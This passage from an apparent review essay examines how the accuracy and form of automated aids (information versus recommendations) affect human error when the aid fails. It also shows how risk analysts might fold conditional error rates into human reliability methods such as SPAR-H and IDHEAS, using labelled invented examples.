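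Being able to check the aid may matter as much as the aid's form. In both of Liechty's experiments, the image of the bag stayed on the screen with the aid's output. In an earlier luggage experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues (2006), which Liechty describes, the image disappeared when the recommendation appeared, and people did worse with an unreliable recommendation than with an unreliable location aid. Liechty suggests that there may have been no such difference in the later experiment because people could still see the image. If so, some of the apparent harm from recommendations in the earlier experiment came from removing the image.

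The same accuracy can also be more useful for some forms of advice than for others. An aid that recommends whether to stop or pass a bag, and is right 60 percent of the time, is only slightly better than a coin toss. An aid that picks the best of a dozen battlefield pairings 60 percent of the time is far better than guessing. People had good reason to ignore the first aid and some reason to follow the second, so the "60 percent reliable" conditions in the two experiments are not closely comparable.

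### Air traffic control

Air traffic studies suggest that imperfect recommendations can still be useful, though they don't compare forms of advice at each level of accuracy. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, 24 participants handled simulated traffic, half at medium density and half at high. They worked without an aid and with one that detected conflicts between aircraft and recommended how to resolve them. The aid was reliable in one condition and unreliable in two others, which differed in how much time participants had before a secondary conflict.

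The aid improved performance and reduced workload compared with manual work, even when it was imperfect, and it did not reduce situation awareness. Participants trusted the unreliable aid less but did not depend on it less. This fits poorly with the proposed interaction, because if people depend on recommendations just as much when the aid is less accurate, then making mistakes rarer does not make people less critical. However, participants used both reliable and unreliable versions of the same aid, so habits from one might have carried over to the other.

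The study's conclusion applies only to aids above a "threshold of assistance", and its performance measures combine cases where the aid was right with cases where it was wrong. An aid can improve performance overall even when people often make commission errors, as happened in the students' monitoring task.

Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) added a display of the vertical traffic situation to a conflict resolution aid, so controllers had information as well as advice. Both the display and the aid improved performance and situation awareness for novices and professional controllers, even when the aid was imperfect. These results weaken the argument that imperfect recommendations are a mistake in all high-risk work. But a display that supplements recommendations is a different design from one that replaces them, and an average benefit doesn't show whether the display helped people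 catch wrong advice.

Support at an earlier stage did less well in another air traffic experiment. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. They also found weak evidence that an aid prone to misses did more harm than one prone to false alarms.

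Comparing these results gives only weak evidence that imperfect information is more harmful than imperfect advice, the reverse of the battlefield result. When an aid misses a conflict, the controller may not know there is a problem, whereas poor advice on resolving a conflict at least draws attention to it. The studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so the stage of automation is only one possible explanation.

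### The form of AI advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was 75 percent accurate in every condition. The form of the advice changed how often participants followed it, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong. Because the AI's accuracy didn't vary, the experiment couldn't test how accuracy and the form of advice interact.

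From the first condition to the last, people followed wrong advice about 8.8 percentage points more often for every 10-point increase in following correct advice. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, overall accuracy rises by 5.3 points (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 8.8), even though the error rate when the AI is wrong rises by 8.8 points. A team that chose the form of advice by overall accuracy would therefore choose the one that made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

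If people made the same trade-off between using correct advice and resisting wrong advice whatever the AI's accuracy, a form of advice that encouraged agreement would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 47 percent of the time. But they might give up more protection against wrong advice when the AI is usually right. Zhang and colleagues varied the accuracy of an avatar's suggestions but not their form, so their experiment can't test this interaction between accuracy and form either.

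Gegoff and colleagues crossed the aid's accuracy with the detail of its display. Both displays recommended a plan, so the experiment varied how much the aid explained rather than the stage of automation. Even with 193 participants, the test for an interaction between accuracy and detail was inconclusive.

### The shortage of failures

That inconclusive result is unsurprising, because an interaction in conditional error can be measured only on trials where the aid is wrong. In 50 trials, a 60 percent reliable aid is wrong 20 times, an 80 percent reliable aid 10 times, and a 98 percent reliable aid once. The most accurate condition therefore provides the least evidence about error, although it usually matters most to someone choosing an aid for dangerous work.

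Comparing two differences also takes more data than measuring one. With the invented error rates at the start, if each person used one aid and met one failure, an experimenter would need about 40 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 30-point difference at 80 percent accuracy. Detecting the 20-point interaction would take about 180 people in each of four groups, or roughly 710 in total.

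Showing each person more failures adds less information than testing more people, because some people follow nearly all advice and others check nearly all of it. If the correlation between one person's responses to any two wrong outputs is .5, ten failures shown to one person provide about as much information as 1.8 failures each shown to a different person, and 20 provide about as much as 1.9. Having each person use every form of support works better, because their general tendency to follow advice largely cancels out when the forms are compared. However, a failure by one aid can make them suspicious of the next.

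Frequent failures also change the behaviour the experimenter is trying to measure. Over the same number of trials, people with a 60 percent reliable aid meet twice as many wrong outputs as people with an 80 percent reliable one. This extra practice may make them better at rejecting wrong advice. In the second Berlin life-support experiment, a single earlier failure made participants much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

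Practice of this kind could produce the pattern in the battlefield experiment if it helped people reject wrong recommendations more than wrong information. The greater harm at 80 percent reliability would then come partly from people having seen fewer failures, and people using a 60 percent reliable aid might be just as vulnerable the first time it gave bad advice. The result would still matter, because a more accurate aid does give people less practice. But training with deliberate failures might then remove much of the interaction between accuracy and stage without making the aid less accurate.

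An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving each person only one wrong output, after either a short or a long run of correct ones. At each run length, some people would receive information and others a recommendation. The second Berlin experiment varied the length of the run, with no detectable effect, but gave all participants the same form of support.

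## From moderators to estimated error probabilities

When a hospital or power plant introduces an automated aid, risk analysts have to estimate how often the aid's failures will lead to human errors, often before such experiments can be done. They usually use human reliability analysis, a group of methods for estimating the probability that people will fail at a task. Analysts typically start with a basic error rate for that type of task and adjust it for performance shaping factors, conditions such as stress, training and display quality.

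An aid's accuracy and degree of automation resemble these factors, but accuracy affects both how often the aid fails and how likely people are to miss each failure. An analyst who raised the human error rate for a more accurate aid without accounting for its less frequent failures could conclude that a safer aid was more dangerous.

### Uncaught failures

Here let *q* be the conditional error rate. In the identity that splits overall error by whether the aid is right or wrong, the part that comes from the aid's failures is

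uncaught failures = (1 − *r*) × *q*.

Suppose *q* equals *r*, so that people go along with 70 percent of the failures of a 70 percent accurate aid. Probability matching would imply this if people couldn't tell wrong output from right.

| Aid's accuracy | Aid failures per 1,000 cases | Conditional error rate | Uncaught failures per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| 70% | 300 | 70% | 210 |
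| 90% | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 10 | 99% | about 10 |

People catch 30 percent of an aid's failures when it is 70 percent accurate and only 1 percent when it is 99 percent accurate, but the more accurate aid still leads to about 95 percent fewer uncaught failures.

A similar result holds for any straight line *q* = *a* + *br* with *b* positive. The share of uncaught failures is then

(1 − *r*)(*a* + *br*) = *a* + (*b* − *a*)*r* − *br*².

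The derivative is *b* − *a* − 2*br*, so the total peaks at *r* = (*b* − *a*) / (2*b*) and falls as *r* increases further. When *q* equals *r*, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so the peak is at 50 percent. If *a* is larger than *b*, the peak lies below zero, so every improvement in accuracy reduces uncaught failures.

If people's error rate when the aid fails rises in a straight line with the aid's accuracy, uncaught failures peak halfway between 100 percent and the accuracy at which the line reaches zero errors. For example, if people caught every failure of an 80 percent accurate aid and their error rate rose in a straight line from there, uncaught failures would increase until the aid was 90 percent accurate.

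A simpler rule for comparing two aids holds whatever the shape of the relation. If the new aid fails half as often as the old one, uncaught failures can increase only if the conditional error rate more than doubles, which is impossible if that rate is already 50 percent or more. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues it was 53 percent, so an aid that failed half as often could not have led to more uncaught failures.

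### When a better aid lets more failures through

Switching to a more accurate aid can do the most harm when people checked the old one very well. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) considers AI that helps nuclear regulators review safety documents, and warns that a 95 percent accurate aid may cause its worst failures after reviewers have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Even if they stopped checking altogether, at most 50 failures per 1,000 cases could get through. But if the same reviewers had caught 90 percent of the failures of a 70 percent accurate aid, only 30 per 1,000 cases would have got through, so switching to the more accurate aid and no longer checking it would make things worse.

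An abrupt change in checking can have the same effect. An operator who checks every silence when an alarm's NPV is 90 percent, but none when it is 98 percent, misses no problems with the first alarm and 20 per 1,000 silences with the second. Participants in the experiment by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek changed less abruptly, checking about 40 percent of silences at an NPV of 93 percent and none at 98 percent. If their checks always worked, and they checked wrong silences as often as correct ones, they would have missed 42 problems per 1,000 silences with the worse alarm and 20 with the better one.

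Error rates may also follow an S-shaped curve. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft collection of human error data for the NRC by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, notes that many experiments have found this relation between error rates and the severity of a performance shaping factor. With such a curve, a more accurate aid could leave more failures uncaught. In an invented example, if the conditional error rate were 5 percent at 70 percent accuracy, 73 percent at 90 percent and 94 percent at 99 percent, uncaught failures per 1,000 cases would rise from 15 to 73 before falling to about 9.

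The conditional error rate can rise even when people check as they did before, because developers may fix an aid's obvious failures first, leaving those that are harder to notice. The NRC collection includes six experts' estimates of how often a licensed nuclear crew would fail to consult another source of information when its main source was wrong. They put the probability at 1.2 percent if the error was obvious and 32 percent if it wasn't.

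Suppose these estimates apply to an aid that fails on 100 of 1,000 cases, and 80 of those failures are obvious. About seven of the 100 failures lead to human error, a conditional error rate of 7 percent. If developers then fix all the obvious failures, the aid's accuracy rises from 90 to 98 percent, but the conditional error rate rises from 7 to 32 percent. About six failures still lead to human error, so a fivefold reduction in the aid's failures has hardly reduced human error. An analyst should therefore check which failures an improvement removes before assuming that better accuracy means proportionally fewer accidents.

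### Choosing between information and a recommendation

The same accounting can help decide how much of a task to automate. Suppose a hospital can buy software that only supplies information or a version that also recommends a decision. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Information | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate when the aid is right | 10% | 5% |
| Error rate when the aid is wrong | 40% | 70% |
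| Errors per 1,000 cases with a 95% accurate aid | 95 + 20 = 115 | 47.5 + 35 = 82.5 |
| Cost if errors after a failure count ten times as much | 95 + 200 = 295 | 47.5 + 350 = 397.5 |

At 95 percent accuracy, the recommendation prevents more errors than it causes. But if errors after an aid failure are ten times as harmful as errors when the aid works, perhaps because the aid tends to fail on the sickest patients, the hospital should prefer information alone.

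More generally, let *B* be the reduction in error when the aid is right, *D* the increase when it is wrong, and *c* the cost of an error after an aid failure relative to an ordinary error. The recommendation is worthwhile when *r* × *B* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *c* × *D*, or

*r* > *cD* / (*cD* + *B*).

Here *B* is 5 points and *D* is 30 points. The aid must be more than about 86 percent accurate if all errors are equally serious, and more than about 98 percent accurate if errors after a failure are ten times as serious.

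The value of *D* is usually very uncertain, so an analyst should check how the answer changes with it. This table keeps *B* at 5 points.

| Increase in conditional error | Accuracy needed, equal costs | Accuracy needed, tenfold cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50% | 91% |
| 10 points | 67% | 95% |
| 30 points | 86% | 98% |
| 50 points | 91% | 99% |

The results of the first Berlin life-support experiment were compatible with recommended actions changing the error rate when the aid fails by anything from a 27-point reduction to a 39-point increase. If recommendations reduce the error rate by 5 points when the aid is correct, and errors are equally harmful in both cases, the recommendations might be worth having at any accuracy, or only above 89 percent. If errors made when the aid fails are ten times as harmful, the upper figure is 99 percent. The experiment can't settle the choice, but a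 99.5 percent accurate aid would be worthwhile across the whole range if the experiment applies to the hospital's staff and the other assumptions hold.

The calculation also assumes *D* stays the same as accuracy changes, but in the simulated battle, wrong recommendations seemed to do more harm when the aid was more reliable. If *D* grew from 30 to 50 points as accuracy rose, a 98.5 percent accurate aid would no longer be good enough at a tenfold cost. An analyst should therefore use the *D* expected at the accuracy of the aid being considered.

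### Expected cost and rare problems

This reasoning follows Sheridan and Parasuraman's (2000) *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, which gives a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a fault. The method uses the miss and false alarm rates of each, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from correct ones, and the prior probability of a fault. The "failure" in the title is a fault in the monitored system, such as a leaking pipe, and the automation can be right or wrong about it.

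If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost per case is

*p* × *M* × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *p*) × *F* × (cost of a needless action),

where *p* is the probability of a fault, *M* the miss rate and *F* the false alarm rate. Sheridan and Parasuraman note that their method can also compare modes of automation. To apply it to a person working with an aid, an analyst needs *M* and *F* for the two together, and the conditional error rates supply them. If people always respond correctly when the aid is right, *M* is the aid's miss rate multiplied by the conditional rate of omission errors. *F* is the aid's false alarm rate multiplied by the conditional rate of commission errors.

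Suppose an alarm misses 25 percent of faults and sounds in 25 percent of harmless cases. If operators go along with 60 percent of its misses and 40 percent of its false alarms, then *M* is 15 percent and *F* is 10 percent. Unaided, they would miss 20 percent of faults and act needlessly in 5 percent of harmless cases. A miss counts as 20 units of loss and a needless action as one.

| Faults per 1,000 cases | Cost with the alarm | Cost without the alarm |
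|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 + 90 = 390 | 400 + 45 = 445 |
| 10 | 30 + 99 = 129 | 40 + 49.5 = 89.5 |

The alarm is worth having when faults are common but not when they are rare, even though its hit and false alarm rates are the same in both cases. The second row is probably too pessimistic, because the alarm's PPV would fall from 25 to about 3 percent, so operators would obey fewer false alarms. They might also ignore more true alarms, which would violate the assumption that they always respond correctly when the aid is right.

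### How existing methods handle an aid's errors

Established methods of human reliability analysis have no ready-made adjustment for an aid's accuracy or degree of automation. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) review several of these methods for the NRC in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*. One of them, SPAR-H, multiplies a basic error rate for diagnosis or action by a number for each of eight factors, including complexity, training and ergonomics.

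Multipliers work better on small basic error rates than on the higher rates found in automation experiments. If people already go along with 40 percent of an aid's failures, a multiplier of three gives an impossible 120 percent. Baweja and colleagues point out that SPAR-H can produce error probabilities above 100 percent.

IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's newer tool, adds the effects of most factors before applying them. Suppose high accuracy would double a 10 percent conditional error rate and a recommendation would triple it. Multiplying the effects gives 60 percent, whereas adding the increases gives 40 percent. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight experts, who generally had no strong view on which was right and described their method's formula as a historical convention. Studies that examined the question seem to support adding, but most of the experts thought the factors affect one another.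 The few experiments that vary accuracy and stage together don't yet show how to combine the effects for automated aids.

An analyst could fit an AI adviser into an existing factor, such as interface quality, complexity, training or perhaps teamwork. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) consider these options in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, but caution that nobody set the factors' values with AI in mind. They would prefer new task types and factors. They also warn that analysts could easily overestimate how well people who rarely act will perform when they must take over in an emergency, and that an analysis could soon become outdated if the AI system keeps learning.

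Recent proposals include the aid's errors in the accident model. *Human Reliability Analysis*, an online summary from 2026, recommends adding branches to event trees, which diagram the possible sequences of events in an accident. One branch would cover whether the AI's recommendation is correct, and another whether the operator follows it. A companion page treats following wrong advice, overriding correct advice and accepting fabricated information as separate human failures, each with its own probability. This keeps 1 − *r* and *q* separate, which a single multiplier can't do. But the summary's numbers are only illustrative, and it reports no data from evaluations of AI in nuclear operations as of April 2026.

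In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri use a detailed method called Phoenix to analyse the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which automated software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. They calculate probabilities for the pilots' errors but leave the AI's failure modes and error probabilities to future work. Without those, an analyst can estimate how well pilots would cope with such a failure but not how often it would lead to an accident.

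### Which published numbers can enter a model

| Published quantity | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Human errors on cases where the aid failed | Direct estimate of *q* for similar tasks and failures |
| Aid's hit and false alarm rates | Frequency of each type of aid failure, if the frequency of real problems is known |
| Slope of blind following | Rough projection from a local error rate |
| Overall performance with the aid | Check on the model's total |
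| Return-to-manual performance | Separate estimate for an aid that stops working |
| Ordinal tau | Direction of an effect only |
| The 70 percent threshold | None as a multiplier |

Direct counts are the most useful, even from small studies. Xing and colleagues describe a simulated loss of cooling water at a nuclear plant. Crews had to start an emergency cooling method when the water in two of the three steam generators fell below 12 percent, but the indicators for two generators had stuck at 14 and 16 percent. Seven of ten crews failed to start the cooling on time (95 percent confidence interval about 35 to 93 percent). The crews were also busy trying to lower the pressure, so the stuck indicators may not explain every error. Still, this is rare evidence of how professional crews respond to wrong information, and an analyst could use the interval as a wide range for the error probability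 in a similar failure.

Even direct counts need a clear denominator. The same collection lists how often pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment encountered the early shaking that warns of a stall. They did so on 7.9 percent of approaches with accurate information, 20.6 percent without the display and 73.6 percent with inaccurate information. (The accompanying prose gives the first two figures in the opposite order, but the table's order agrees with the stall rates.) The entry labels the last condition "(30%) inaccurate information", so 73.6 percent could be mistaken for the average with a display that is wrong 30 percent of the time. It is almost certainly the rate on only those approaches where the information was wrong. The average would then be about 28 percent (0.3 × 73.6 + 0.7 × 7.9), and using 73.6 percent instead would overstate overall error by a factor of more than two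 and a half.

Medical studies can lead to the opposite mistake. Stein cites rates of 6 to 11 percent for clinicians who changed a correct answer to a wrong one after receiving automated advice. If clinicians did this in 8 percent of all consultations, and the advice was wrong in 20 percent, they would have made the harmful change in up to 40 percent of consultations with wrong advice. Using 8 percent as the conditional error rate would then understate it by up to a factor of five.

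Analysts can use Schuler's slopes in a model to project a new rate from one measured on site. Suppose operators obey 30 percent of false alarms from an alarm with a PPV of 60 percent, and a new alarm has a PPV of 80 percent. Schuler's slope of .74 for blind compliance suggests that they would obey about 45 percent of the new alarm's false alarms. Obeyed false alarms would then fall from 120 to about 90 per 1,000 alarms. They would rise only if the slope were above 1.5, about twice Schuler's estimate. The analyst can therefore have some confidence in the direction of the change, even though the slope measures blind following rather than error.

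Error probabilities need to be projected separately for alarms and silences. In an experiment Schuler ran with 25 people in each of five conditions, participants adapted their responses to alarms according to the PPV and their responses to silences according to the NPV. A single slope on overall accuracy would hide this difference.

The taus can't provide a multiplier, because they reflect the order of results but not their size. An analyst could instead follow the rules in Xing and colleagues' report, which give a factor a provisional weight of 1.2 when studies find that it harms performance but can't link the harm to an error rate. Under that rule, a tau of −.34 and one of −.90 would both lead to a 20 percent increase. That may be far too small, but it avoids converting a rank correlation into a probability.

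The 70 percent threshold isn't a multiplier either, because it concerns overall performance rather than conditional error. An analyst who wants a break-even point should calculate it from the error rates for the specific task.

### Ranges and local measurements

Given this uncertainty, an analyst should enter *q* as a range, vary it separately from the aid's accuracy, and report where the decision changes. For an aid that fails on 5 percent of cases, a conditional error rate of 20 to 80 percent means 10 to 40 uncaught failures per 1,000 cases. An organisation that can tolerate 50 doesn't need a better estimate, but if it can tolerate only 20, the decision depends on whether people catch at least 60 percent of the failures.

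The credit given for a second person's checks also needs a range. In a worked example for simple detection tasks, Xing and colleagues estimate the error rate with team checks by dividing the rate without them by five. For an automated aid, the same division would reduce a 40 percent conditional error rate to 8 percent. But in Skitka's follow-up experiment, a second crew member had no detectable effect on either type of error, so a cautious analyst would also run the model with no credit.

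Where the decision depends on *q*, the organisation can measure it by inserting known failures into realistic exercises. If the true rate is 40 percent, a test of fifty failures, each shown to a different person, would estimate it to within about 14 percentage points. People who expect a test may check more carefully, and frequent test failures would make them more careful still. The measured rate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and the upper end of the range should be raised to allow for this.
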